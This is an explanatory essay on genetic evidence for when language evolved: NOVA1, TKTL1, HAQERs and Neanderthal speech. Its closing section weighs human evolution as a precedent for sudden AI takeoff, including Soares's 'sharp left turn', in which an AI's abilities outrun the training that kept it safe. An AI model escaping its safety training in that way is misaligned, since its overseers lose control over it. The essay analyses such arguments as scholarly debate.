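The researchers recorded pups on the seventh day after birth, alone in a dark box for five minutes: 41 with two human copies, 23 with one and 40 with none. Pups with two human copies made 63 calls a minute and ordinary pups made 78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The humanised pups' calls without a jump in pitch were significantly quieter. A smaller share of their calls had pitch jumps, and more of those calls were high-pitched. Pups with one human copy fell in between on pitch, as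 expected if the amount of the human protein mattered.

The adult recordings covered 40 males, 13 of them with two human copies. Each met a female in heat for five minutes on three occasions. Humanised males made 166 calls a minute and ordinary males 145, again not a significant difference. The significant differences were in small parts of their repertoire. Humanised males' long calls without pitch jumps, which made up 29 per cent of jump-free calls, were lower in pitch. Among calls above 100 kilohertz, about 8.5 per cent of the total, their calls with pitch jumps varied more in pitch.

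Tajima and colleagues note some similarities with the calls of humanised *Foxp2* mice, but the *NOVA1* change raised the pitch of some pup calls and lowered that of some adult calls, the reverse of what the *Foxp2* change did. Mothers also may not notice the difference, since they showed no preference when the researchers played recordings of both kinds of pup through speakers at opposite ends of a box.

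The NOVA1 protein's location in the brain is another reason for caution. In mice, it is especially abundant in the periaqueductal gray, a part of the midbrain that triggers innate calls in both mice and primates, whereas human speech depends heavily on the cortex. NOVA1 is active in the cortex too, and the researchers think it may influence calls from there, but the experiment doesn't show whether it acts through the midbrain or the cortex.

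They propose that the change "may have contributed" to neural systems for more complex vocal communication, but they do not claim to have found the gene for language. They also say it is unclear how well other mice can recognise the altered calls. Even their proposal goes beyond the evidence from the mice, because the experiment did not test vocal learning, words or grammar. Molz and colleagues conclude that any connection with spoken language will remain speculative until someone studies the speech of people with the ancestral form.

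### The dispute over brain organoids

Four years before the mouse experiment, Trujillo and colleagues had done the reverse and put the archaic form of *NOVA1* into human cells. They edited the gene in stem cells derived from two people, then grew the cells into cortical organoids, small clumps of tissue that reproduce some features of early brain development.

Organoids with the archaic form were smaller than ordinary ones, and their surfaces were more ridged. Fewer of their cells were dividing, and more were dying. The activity of 277 genes differed between the two kinds of organoid. After two months, the researchers found 166 differences in splicing, many of them in genes that help form connections between neurons. The archaic organoids also made less of several proteins found at those connections, and their neurons fired in more frequent bursts but with less synchrony. As in the later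 mice, both forms of the protein attached to nearly the same places on RNA.

These effects are surprisingly large for the swap of two similar amino acids. Maricic and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids"*, offered another explanation. They reported that some of the cell lines had lost the target DNA from one of the two copies of the chromosome. Editing begins by cutting the DNA, and a cell sometimes loses a piece of it while repairing the cut. A test of the edited site would then find only the archaic letter, and the cell would appear to have two archaic copies when it had one. The organoids might have developed differently because they were missing one copy of an important gene.

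Herai, Szeto and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1"*, objected that the critics had relied on a computer analysis of the sequencing data and had done no experiments. They agreed that some of the alleged defects, if real, could change the cells' genetic make-up, but said they could confirm almost none of them in the laboratory.

Riesenberg, Kanis and colleagues (2023), some of them from the Leipzig group that had raised the objection, came closer to settling the matter with an experiment in *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust*. They had developed a way to block the error-prone repair of cuts, so that cells instead copy the intended change from a template. With ordinary editing, 69 per cent of the cell lines had an abnormal number of copies of the *NOVA1* site, compared with 3 per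 cent with the new method. In organoids grown from the cleanly edited cells, the archaic form had no effect on size or shape.

This is strong evidence that editing errors at this gene are common enough to produce misleading results, and it makes the original differences in size and shape doubtful. It does not rule out subtler effects on neurons. Stem cells can also vary in how they respond to the same change, which might explain part of the disagreement. Trujillo and colleagues had warned that unnoticed editing errors could be responsible. They added that an archaic protein in an otherwise modern cell may produce something "neither human nor Neanderthal nor Denisovan", because the genes it works with have also changed since the split.

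CARTA's *Neanderthalizing brain organoids* (2026) summarises a talk that Alysson Muotri, who led the 2021 study, gave at a San Diego research centre in February 2026. It reports that lead exposure disrupted *FOXP2* activity in organoids with the archaic form of *NOVA1*. His team also found signs of lead exposure in fossil teeth of human relatives spanning more than two million years. He suggests that the modern form gave people an advantage by protecting the developing brain from lead. If so, the variant would have spread because it prevented damage rather than because it created a new ability. The summary also describes the archaic organoids as maturing faster, while the 2021 paper reported that they developed more slowly. Until independent groups repeat the work with cleanly edited cells, these findings add little to the case that *NOVA1* affected language.

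### TKTL1 and the number of neurons

*TKTL1* is a candidate for a different ability. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but brains of equal size can contain different numbers of neurons. Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, studied one amino acid in the TKTL1 protein that is lysine in Neanderthals and arginine in nearly all living people. Max Planck Neuroscience reports that, among the fetal cells that produce the cortex's neurons, those in the frontal lobe contain the most TKTL1.

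The researchers put extra copies of either the modern or the Neanderthal form into the developing brains of mice and ferrets. Only the modern form increased the number of basal radial glia, cells that can divide repeatedly and produce many neurons. It did not increase the number of intermediate progenitors, which also produce neurons. Disabling the gene in human fetal brain tissue reduced the number of basal radial glia. Replacing arginine with lysine in human organoids reduced the numbers of both basal radial glia and neurons.

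Several kinds of experiment therefore gave consistent results, which is stronger evidence than the *NOVA1* organoids provided. But drawing conclusions about Neanderthals from cells was a large step. Anneline Pinson said in the Max Planck Society's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neanderthals* that it was reasonable to assume that modern humans have more neurons in the frontal lobe than Neanderthals had. Her colleague Wieland Huttner said in MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals* that it was "tempting to speculate" that the change had improved our cognitive abilities.

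This time Muotri was among the critics. In *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* (2023), Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri pointed out that some living people have the supposed Neanderthal form of TKTL1, and disputed that it explains differences between brains. Tajima and colleagues put the share of people with this form at 0.03 to 0.2 per cent and say that the original claim rested on genomes of European ancestry. If that share held worldwide, it would mean millions of people.

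Pinson, Maricic and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"* (2023) that geneticists already knew about these carriers, who have no obvious symptoms. They wrote that the experiments show an effect on the developing brain, and that whether it has consequences for adults is "another question". This defends the laboratory result but removes most of its interest for human evolution, because a change that made no difference to adults could hardly have made them think better.

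Molz and colleagues found 62 adults in the UK Biobank with the archaic form of TKTL1: 45 women with one copy, one woman with two, and 16 men. The men are especially informative because they have only one X chromosome, and so no modern copy to compensate. The archaic form was much more common in people of African ancestry (about 1 in 460) than in those of European ancestry (about 1 in 26,000). This suggests that it survived in Africa from before the modern form became common, although the African figure comes from only 11 people.

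Five unrelated carriers, four of them men, had brain scans. The area and thickness of their frontal cortex mostly fell within the range of the middle half of 2,145 people with the modern form. The researchers also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of 600 similar people. Four of the nine male carriers had a college or university degree.

Five scans can't rule out a modest effect, and the thickness and area of the cortex are only indirect measures of how many neurons it contains. The Biobank's volunteers also aren't typical of the population, and people with serious difficulties may be less likely to take part. But the laboratory results had suggested a large effect, which should have been visible, especially in the men. The degrees show that nobody needs the modern form of *TKTL1* for language or advanced reasoning. If it contributed anything to either, other genes can make up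 for its absence.

### Compared with FOXP2

As with *FOXP2*, researchers found that the *NOVA1* and *TKTL1* proteins differed between species, saw a change in animals or cells, and suggested that the difference had helped to make people what they are. Broader samples of living people later weakened the claims for *FOXP2* and *TKTL1*.

The evidence about timing is much better for *NOVA1* than it was for *FOXP2*. In 2002 nobody could check whether Neanderthals had the human form of a gene. Tajima and colleagues compared four archaic genomes with hundreds of thousands of modern ones and found that the archaic genomes lacked the valine that nearly all modern humans have. Four individuals are still a small sample of two extinct populations, so some archaic humans may have had valine. Of the three genes, *NOVA1* comes closest to what a single-mutation theory requires, because the change arose in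 our lineage and is now nearly universal. But the evidence for selection points to a small advantage and a slow spread, and the evidence for an effect on speech comes from the calls of mice.

Researchers can study people who have only the archaic form of *TKTL1*, but this is practically impossible for *NOVA1*. If 6 in 650,058 copies of *NOVA1* are archaic and people choose partners at random with respect to the gene, only about 1 person in 12 billion would inherit two archaic copies. People with one archaic copy are less informative, and the six known sequences come from anonymous donors whom researchers can't trace. Large biobanks might find more carriers, but Molz and colleagues point out that biobanks seldom include tests of speech or language.

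## Language-related DNA older than the split from Neanderthals

The searches that found *NOVA1* and *TKTL1* covered only protein changes that archaic humans lacked. The rival view is that language depends on a large number of genetic changes, most of them in regulatory regions and many older than the split from archaic humans.

Differences between living people fit the first part of this picture. Eising, Mirza-Schreiber and colleagues (2022), in *Genome-wide analyses of individual differences in quantitatively assessed reading- and language-related skills*, pooled data from 22 groups of volunteers, mostly children and teenagers, tested on reading, spelling and handling the sounds of words. They compared the results with millions of common DNA variants. Among 33,959 people with word-reading scores, they found one place in the genome with a reliable link, where each copy of a variant shifts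 the score by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. They found no reliable links for the other four skills. Common variants together accounted for 13 per cent of the differences in repeating invented words and 26 per cent of the differences in reading them aloud, so a very large number of variants must share the influence. Smaller studies had proposed some 20 genes for reading and language, but only one of them, *DCDC2*, showed a link in the larger sample.

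### Dividing a polygenic score by age

A polygenic score turns such tiny effects into a single number for each person. Researchers first estimate the effect of each variant on a trait in a very large group. They then count how many copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), multiply each count by the estimated effect, and add up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Here *w* is a variant's estimated effect and *x* is the number of copies a person has. If three variants have effects of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, a child with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.03. Real scores often use hundreds of thousands of variants.

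Casten and colleagues took their weights from a study of cognitive performance in about 250,000 people. They then sorted the variants into five classes by the history of the surrounding DNA, covering about 65 million years. The oldest class is DNA that has barely changed across the primates, and the youngest is DNA that sets modern humans apart from Neanderthals. They reasoned that if language evolved mainly in one period, the DNA that changed in that period should have the largest effect on language today.

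For each class they fitted a model of this form:

ability = *a* + *b*₁(score from the class) + *b*₂(score from the rest of the genome) + *b*₃(score from control regions)

The control regions resemble the class in size, chromosome, chemical make-up and distance from genes, but have a different evolutionary history. If *b*₁ is well above zero, the class predicts ability better than expected from its size and location.

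One of the five classes, human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs), makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. Geneticists had mostly looked for DNA that stayed the same in other animals and then changed in people. That method finds old switches that evolution adjusted, but misses new ones that arose in DNA with no previous function. *Adaptive sequence divergence forged new neurodevelopmental enhancers in humans* (2022) instead picked out the regions that had changed fastest, regardless of their earlier function. According to the study, selection changed these regions rapidly before the split from Neanderthals and mostly preserved them afterwards.

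### The Iowa children

The test sample was the 350 Iowa schoolchildren whose 17 assessments yielded seven factors. HAQER scores predicted four of the factors, most clearly the one that mainly reflects sentence repetition, in which a child hears a sentence and says it back. Psychologists consider sentence repetition a good single measure of general language ability. Children one standard deviation above average on the HAQER score did about 0.18 standard deviations better on this factor, on average (*p* = 0.00012). That is a little under 3 points on an IQ-type scale.

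About 300,000 variants from the rest of the genome and the control regions explained 3.7 per cent of the differences in sentence repetition scores. Adding 1,763 variants in HAQERs raised this to 7.7 per cent. Casten and colleagues calculate that the average HAQER variant has 188 times the predictive power of a variant elsewhere.

The sample is too small to support such an exact figure. The researchers ran 35 tests, one for each pairing of five classes with seven factors, and the main result survives a correction for that. But the *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 on either side of 0.18, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 per cent. If it were 1 per cent, the ratio would be about 46 instead of 188. The best of 35 results in a small sample is also more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. As a rough check, Eising and colleagues estimated that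 common variants explain 13 per cent of the variation in repeating invented words. If the figure for sentence repetition is similar, a gain of 4 per cent would mean that a thousandth of the genome accounts for nearly a third of what common variants explain.

HAQER scores did not predict nonverbal IQ (estimate 0.06, *p* = 0.19). In the first preprint, *Rapidly evolved genomic regions shape individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2025) claimed on this basis that HAQERs influence language "but not general cognition". The printed article is more careful and calls for tests of other abilities. That caution is justified, because the gap between 0.18 and 0.06 is uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. Eising and colleagues provide separate support for some distinction between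 language and nonverbal IQ. In their data, the variants that influence reading and language skills overlapped much less with those that influence nonverbal IQ than with those that influence performance on IQ tests as a whole.

The youngest class, which Casten and colleagues call archaic deserts, matters most to the late-mutation hypothesis. Geneticists use that term for long stretches of the genome where interbreeding left almost no Neanderthal DNA in living people. One of the largest deserts contains *FOXP2*. Casten and colleagues graph the estimates for this class but do not discuss them, and they present HAQERs as their main finding.

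Eising and colleagues, by contrast, found that variants in archaic deserts accounted for more of the differences in reading and related skills than the size of the deserts would predict. Both results could be correct, because Eising and colleagues tested different skills and did not test HAQERs, which nobody had yet defined. But their finding does not date a mutation. A desert shows that Neanderthal DNA tended to disappear there after it entered our lineage. Our ancestors may have acquired a beneficial variant in that stretch, or the Neanderthals, who lived in small populations, may have accumulated harmful variants there.

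### Larger samples, smaller effects

Casten and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three larger studies. The effects were mostly in the same direction but much smaller.

The first was SPARK, an American study of autism. Among 29,266 participants, those with higher HAQER scores were slightly more likely to be able to talk in short phrases or sentences (*p* = 0.008). In 620 participants with clinical records, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 more points of verbal IQ (*p* = 0.022) and no clear difference in nonverbal IQ. The strongest result came from 713 parents without autism, in whom the score helped predict language disorders (*p* = 0.00008) but not psychiatric conditions.

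In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, HAQER scores predicted how many spoken words 5,625 American children could recall, with a *p*-value of 0.048. The sample size and *p*-value imply that the score explained about 0.07 per cent of the variation between children, compared with 4 per cent in Iowa. Casten and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to shorter and less uniform tests. A poor test could easily halve the share that a score explains, but is unlikely to reduce it more than 50-fold. An overestimate in the Iowa sample probably accounts for much of the gap.

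An earlier version of the paper also reported that HAQER scores did not predict the ABCD children's reading or vocabulary results. Casten and colleagues took this as a sign that HAQERs affect spoken language more than written language. However, the ABCD vocabulary test is a listening test, in which the child hears a word and chooses a matching picture. HAQER scores did predict listening vocabulary in Iowa, so this result is better described as a partial failure to replicate.

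The researchers needed a different score for UK Biobank, because data from its volunteers had contributed to the original weights. They used weights for word reading from Eising and colleagues' study, which had a much smaller sample. The HAQER part of this score predicted how well 84,433 people remembered sequences of numbers (*p* = 0.002), but it explained only about 0.01 per cent of the differences between them. It also predicted education in 370,830 people, but not performance on visual puzzles in 26,051.

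The estimates in the last comparison do not support Casten and colleagues' interpretation that HAQERs affect verbal abilities in particular. The effect for the puzzles was 0.005, slightly larger than the 0.004 for education, but it missed statistical significance because the sample was 14 times smaller.

The researchers also ran a test that does not depend on polygenic scores. In the genomes of more than 2,000 SPARK participants, they counted rare reversions, places where a person has the letter that the common ancestor of people and chimpanzees had instead of the usual human one. People with more reversions in or near HAQERs were more likely to have a language disorder (*p* = 0.00065) and reached language milestones later. They did not start walking later or have more intellectual disability. This test comes closer than the scores do to testing whether the human changes helped with language,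 because people with reversions lack some of those changes. But the count included DNA up to 10,000 letters from a HAQER, so many of the reversions were probably outside the HAQERs.

Together, the replications make it likely that variants in or near HAQERs have some effect on verbal ability, but they do not show that the effect is large or confined to language.

### From differences today to origins

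Even a large effect on differences between living people would not settle how language originated. Scientific American's *How did humans evolve language?* quotes the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, who took no part in the study. He says we cannot know whether these sequences arose because they gave our ancestors language. He notes that they evolved while the brain was growing quickly, so they may have spread because they promoted brain growth.

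Some of Casten and colleagues' own results fit Pagel's explanation. HAQERs lie unusually often near variants that influence head size at birth. Among 170 non-primate mammal species, those with DNA more like human HAQERs tended to have larger brains and relatively heavier newborns. The same comparison did show a link with vocal learning, the ability to learn new sounds, which 49 of the species have. But most of those 49 are bats, whales or seals, so they represent only a few independent origins of the ability, a problem that statistical correction for kinship only partly solves.

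HAQERs might also affect language through *FOXP2*. Casten and colleagues predicted by computer which proteins bind to the DNA of HAQERs. These regions seem to have gained binding sites for the family of proteins that includes FOXP2 during human evolution, and people with more intact sites repeated sentences better. HAQERs also overlap with DNA that is active in the main neurons of the striatum, a brain region where FOXP2 acts. This mechanism is plausible, but humans have about 50 genes in the FOXP2 family, and many of their proteins bind to similar sequences. Casten and colleagues did not measure whether FOXP2 itself binds to these regions in a growing brain.

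Polygenic scores include only sites where living people differ, so a language mutation that everyone now carries would not affect them. The null result for common *FOXP2* variants has the same limitation. If a universal language mutation occurred 80,000 years ago, as Berwick and Chomsky suggest, Casten and colleagues would probably have got the same results. Their work makes the rival view more plausible but does not rule out a late mutation.

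Human accelerated regions, or HARs, are stretches of DNA that barely changed in other animals and then changed quickly in humans. According to Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, chimpanzee neurons grew more projections when researchers gave them the human versions. Yet variants in HARs did not predict the Iowa children's language scores, perhaps because nearly everyone has the human versions, so they would not explain differences between children.

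A variant can also be younger than the region it is in. HAQERs changed quickly before the split from Neanderthals, but a variant in one of them could have arisen 20,000 years ago. The variants in the score also may not affect language themselves, since each may only tend to be inherited with a nearby variant outside the HAQER that does.

Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues estimated the ages of variants associated with human traits in a preprint that Hawks discusses in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?* The ages peaked about 55,000 years ago, close to Klein's date, and again more than a million years ago. Hawks explains that a recent peak is to be expected even if the variants do nothing, because most variants in any population are young. The recent peak is therefore weak evidence for a late change. The variants associated with traits also included fewer young ones than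 variants in general. Hawks finds the older peak more interesting because it shows that much of the variation in people today predates the split from Neanderthals.

The list of HAQERs is changing. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* compared 20 complete ape and human genomes and identified 1,596 regions. Unlike earlier lists, the new list accounts for variation within species. A method that relies on one genome per species can mistake a region where people vary a lot for one that changed quickly in our lineage.

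### What the Neanderthal scores mean

HAQERs are older than the split, so archaic humans had them too. Casten and colleagues calculated scores for eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans. The ten averaged 0.91 standard deviations above the mean on the HAQER part of the score and 3.02 below it on the part from the rest of the genome. The researchers say the results need careful interpretation but fit the view that archaic humans were capable of complex language.

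Nautilus' *Could Neanderthals Speak Like Us?* (2026) goes further, concluding that Neanderthals very probably had a "similar—or better" capacity for language. But if we take the HAQER score at face value, we should do the same with the general cognition score, which would put the average Neanderthal below about 99.9 per cent of living people. Both scores come from the same weights and method, and neither deserves that much trust.

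Polygenic scores are unreliable outside the population used to calculate their weights, even among living people. Hawks notes that almost 80 per cent of participants in the studies behind such scores had European ancestry as of 2019. These studies find variants that are common in Europeans. Many of those variants arose after the split, so Neanderthals have the ancestral letter at those sites. The scores also leave out variants found only in Neanderthals. A variant's weight may also reflect the effect of a neighbouring variant that Europeans usually inherit with it but Neanderthals did not.

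Chance alone could explain the high HAQER score. A variant with frequency *p* and weight *w* adds 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*² to the variance of scores among living people. Neanderthals were so alike that at most sites nearly all of them had the same letter. If drift determined which letter that was, their shared score would have a variance of 4*p*(1 − *p*)*w*² per site, twice as much. The average score of such a population would typically lie up to about 1.4 standard deviations above or below the mean for living people, so an average of 0.91 is not unusual. Using ten genomes adds little evidence, because close relatives share most of the same letters. Control regions showed no such difference, but that is a single comparison.

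Even an accurate score would not show that Neanderthals spoke. The weights describe small differences between people who all have language, and they are valid only if the rest of the genome is much like that of the people studied. A high score for a chimpanzee, calculated in the same way, would not mean that it could talk. Neanderthals also lacked some changes that nearly all living people have, including the one in *NOVA1*.

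Jacob Michaelson, who led the study, told Scientific American that Neanderthals "certainly had the biological hardware" for language, though "certainly" is too strong for evidence of this kind. In a statement from the University of Iowa (2026), he compared HAQERs to instructions for building the brain's hardware, and language to software. By this comparison, Neanderthals could have had brains capable of supporting language without ever fully developing it. According to the same statement, their overall cognitive abilities were probably far different from ours.

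### Why the scores stayed level

Casten and colleagues also calculated scores for 3,244 people who lived in western Eurasia between 18,775 and 150 years ago. The general cognition score rose over this period, while the HAQER score stayed level. If HAQER variants improve language, selection should have made them more common.

The researchers suggest that the same variants make babies' heads larger, and that larger heads made birth more dangerous for mother and child. The benefit and the danger would balance, so both forms of each variant would survive. HAQERs do contain unusually many variants at intermediate frequencies, as this explanation predicts. But a high mutation rate could contribute to the same pattern, as Casten and colleagues acknowledge, and so could the way earlier lists of HAQERs were compiled.

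The direct evidence for the danger comes from the ABCD children. Their HAQER score had a correlation of 0.69 with a combined measure of birth complications and 0.66 with a combined measure of cognition. These figures are far too high to take literally, because the same score explained less than a tenth of a per cent of the differences in word recall in the same study. The method picks the combination of measures with the highest correlation, and Casten and colleagues warn that this affects the size of the result. A simpler explanation is that the HAQER variants affect ability so little that selection hardly acted on them.

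The rise in the general score is also uncertain. Waves of migrants changed the ancestry of western Eurasians during this period, and small errors in the weights can add up to a false trend. Geneticists once thought that selection had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two teams found that much of the evidence disappeared when they used weights less affected by differences in ancestry. The University of Iowa statement describes another problem with the weights. Parents with certain variants may provide a home richer in language, so part of a variant's apparent effect may come from the parents' behaviour. Michaelson hopes to separate the two effects by studying the families that the Iowa children, now adults, have started.

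### The fossil case for Neanderthal speech

The case for Neanderthal language does not depend on polygenic scores. In 2013, Dediu and Levinson traced language back half a million years using fossils, artefacts and the few archaic genes then available.

The best-known fossil is a hyoid, a small bone in the throat that anchors the tongue, from a Neanderthal who lived about 60,000 years ago at Kebara in Israel. It looks almost exactly like a modern one, unlike the hyoid of a chimpanzee. Neanderthals also had a wide spinal canal in the chest, like us and unlike earlier human relatives. MacLarnon and Hewitt (1999) connect this with the fine control of breathing that people need to speak in long phrases. Conde-Valverde, Martínez and colleagues (2021) reconstructed Neanderthal ears from scans and found them sensitive to about the same range of sounds as ours, including the frequencies of many consonants.

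Most of these traits bear on speech rather than language, and they could have evolved for other reasons. Better control of breathing might have helped with running or swimming. The position of the larynx affects the range of vowels a speaker can produce, but it cannot be determined from the hyoid. In 1971 Lieberman and Crelin reconstructed a Neanderthal vocal tract and concluded that it could not produce vowels such as those in "see" and "shoe". Boë and colleagues disputed this in 2002, calculating that Neanderthals could produce as wide a range of vowels as we can. Even with a narrower range, they could have had language, because a language can work with few vowels.

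Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall replied to Dediu and Levinson in 2013 with *Neanderthal language? Just-so stories take center stage*. They argued that a capacity to make sounds is not a capacity for syntax, and that Neanderthals left no clear evidence of symbolic thought. The first point holds, since parrots can produce recognisable words without grammar. The second has weakened as evidence such as the Krapina talons has accumulated. That argument also works less well for Berwick than for the others, because he and Chomsky hold that language began as a tool for thinking, which a species could have used for a long time without making ornaments.

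In *Neanderthal language revisited* (2018), Dediu and Levinson accepted that genetic data pointed to some cognitive differences between Neanderthals and modern humans. They found this unsurprising after hundreds of thousands of years of partly separate evolution, and maintained that Neanderthals were fully articulate. Gokhman and colleagues (2020) later found signs of larger differences. They reconstructed chemical marks on archaic DNA that indicate which genes were active, and found that the marks on genes affecting the face and voice box had changed more than most in our lineage after the split. The marks came mainly from bone, so they are better evidence about anatomy than about the brain. The result suggests that Neanderthal voices may have sounded different from ours, and that some of the relevant changes in gene regulation came after the split.

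Neanderthals could also have had part of what we call language, such as a large vocabulary and short sentences. The evidence fits this about as well as it fits full language, and no known fossil or artefact distinguishes between the two.

### Duplicated genes and the growth of the cortex

Other old changes have clearer effects in the laboratory. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a stretch of DNA, and the spare copy of a gene can then take on a new role. Three such duplications, which no other living ape has in working form, affect the growth or wiring of the cortex.

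| Gene | Approximate date | Effect in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B* | 5 million years ago | More of the cells that produce neurons; a larger, sometimes folded cortex |
| *NOTCH2NL* | 3 to 4 million years ago | Stem cells in the cortex keep dividing for longer before turning into neurons |
| *SRGAP2C* | 2.4 million years ago | Connections between neurons mature more slowly and become more numerous |

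Researchers estimated the dates from the number of differences between the copies or, for *NOTCH2NL*, from when a later change repaired a broken copy. All three genes are far older than *Homo sapiens*, and archaic humans had them too. Hawks mentions *ARHGAP11B* among several old changes that researchers have proposed as causes of human brain evolution, and notes that some such proposals were false starts.

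The protein made by *SRGAP2C* attaches to the one made by the original gene and disables it. Charrier, Joshi and colleagues (2012) put the human copy into neurons of growing mice and found that the neurons developed denser spines, the tiny knobs through which they receive signals. Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021) then bred mice with the gene. Neurons in the upper layers of the cortex received more connections from other parts of the cortex, and the mice became better at learning to tell sensations apart. The gene therefore changes wiring even in an animal that does not otherwise have a human brain. Klein's hypothesis requires a mutation with this kind of effect, but *SRGAP2C* is about 50 times as old as the mutation he proposed.

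Fiddes, Lodewijk and colleagues (2018) removed the *NOTCH2NL* genes from human stem cells and grew organoids from the cells. The organoids produced neurons too early. People missing the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones. This suggests that the number of copies still matters in people, although other genes in the stretch may contribute.

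*ARHGAP11B* has the most dramatic effects. When Florio, Albert and colleagues (2015) put the gene into mouse embryos, the number of neuron-producing cells rose, and the normally smooth cortex began to fold in about half of the embryos. Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) put it into marmosets, small monkeys with a smooth cortex, and the fetuses grew a larger cortex with folds.

The same laboratory traced these effects to a single DNA letter. Florio and colleagues reported in 2016 that the duplicated gene was at first much like the original and could not have increased the number of neuron-producing cells. Later, one letter changed from C to G. Cells then cut the gene's RNA in a different place, which removed 55 letters from the RNA and gave the protein a new ending of 47 amino acids. When the researchers undid the change, the protein no longer increased the number of neuron-producing cells.

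This is the best available evidence that one small mutation can have a large effect on the brain, which is the part of Berwick and Chomsky's argument that most needs support. It does not support their date, since Neanderthals and Denisovans have the same DNA letter. The mutation also had this effect only because an earlier duplication had supplied a spare gene. Its known effect is to increase the number of neurons, and having more neurons may have helped with many abilities besides language.

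## The human precedent in arguments about sudden AI progress

The *ARHGAP11B* mutation shows that one changed letter of DNA can have a large effect on a brain. Some people who expect sudden leaps in AI ability draw a broader lesson from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about 6 million years ago and still have similar DNA and brain layouts. Yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees' survival depends largely on people leaving them enough forest. They argue that if a small difference in design made humans so much more powerful, a small change to an AI system's design could produce a discontinuity, a jump in ability much larger than the preceding trend would predict.

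*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes human evolution as the evidence people usually give for discontinuous progress. In its summary, apelike ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees gave rise, in a geologically short time, to a species with language, art and science. A late mutation for language would greatly strengthen the argument, because it would reduce the biological difference to almost nothing and the time to a few thousand years. But the argument's best-known defenders make little use of such a mutation.

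### What Yudkowsky and Soares rely on

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online how quickly an AI might outstrip the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a very fast rise, which he called a hard takeoff. In his post *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once somebody adds the last gear. He acknowledged that six million years is enough for many complex adaptations, so the gap could instead be the sum of a cascade of changes. As evidence for a threshold, he cited the similar gross anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains and a "sudden cultural revolution" only a few tens of thousands of years ago.

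Klein tried to explain this same revolution. Yudkowsky suggested that it happened because brains had become better at modelling and controlling themselves, or because people had become more curious, rather than because of language. He also noted that the "last gear" could only be a metaphor, because evolution cannot build a machine around a part that does not yet exist.

*Surprised by Brains*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, is a dialogue between two imaginary observers of early humans. The sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our genome and concludes that they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer offers several reasons why they might not be, including a single missing gear and a long series of changes that chimpanzees have not started on. So even in 2008, Yudkowsky's case did not depend on a single mutation.

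Yudkowsky later made a different argument, which does not need a jump. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks how much ability each further round of evolution added. If improving a mind became much harder at each step, human evolution should have slowed sharply. Instead, he argues, brain size and other signs of ability rose at a steady or slightly increasing pace. Evolution produced this without foresight, so engineers should do better, and an AI that can improve its own design should do better still, because it can use each gain to find the next. Whether its progress would accelerate or fizzle out depends on whether each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same size.

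Part of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour saving the energy, and brains would shrink. But human brains grew to about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He infers that better designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. That is plausible, but cooking and richer food could also have provided more energy for large brains, which might then have grown without any improvement in design.

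He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees, for example, should have reached simple speech in the time our ancestors took to get from simple speech to full syntax. The evidence on Neanderthals weakens this point. If they wore ornaments and could speak, at least one other lineage did nearly catch up, and we have no near equal today partly because it died out.

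A late mutation would not do much to support the use of human evolution as a precedent for sudden AI progress. One lucky change is weak evidence about how hard the next improvement will be. A long run of modest gains, which is what Yudkowsky says happened, would be better evidence.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the comparison with human evolution for a different purpose. He predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to extend far beyond the situations it was trained on while the training that kept it safe stops working. He points out that people landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and that they use contraception although natural selection favoured having children. He adds that the arrival of our species sharply changed the trend in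 measures such as how fast and high animals can travel and how much cargo they can carry. He mentions no mutation, date or role for language, so the late-mutation hypothesis has no bearing on his argument.

However, his measures show why the timing matters. People first flew freely in 1783, in a balloon over Paris, when *Homo sapiens* was about 300,000 years old. The altitude curve was flat for nearly all of that time. Its sudden rise shows how far a human brain can eventually go, but it did not follow any known change in the brain. Soares acknowledges that critics credit culture, and he chooses not to argue the point.

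Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which compares intelligence to a pile of uranium. Adding a little more uranium raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above it, and the reaction runs away, even though the individual neutrons haven't changed. Human and chimpanzee brains look very similar, so the supplement treats the difference in ability between the two species as evidence of at least one such threshold, an argument that doesn't require a new brain part or a lucky mutation.

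### Hanson, Henrich and the power of culture

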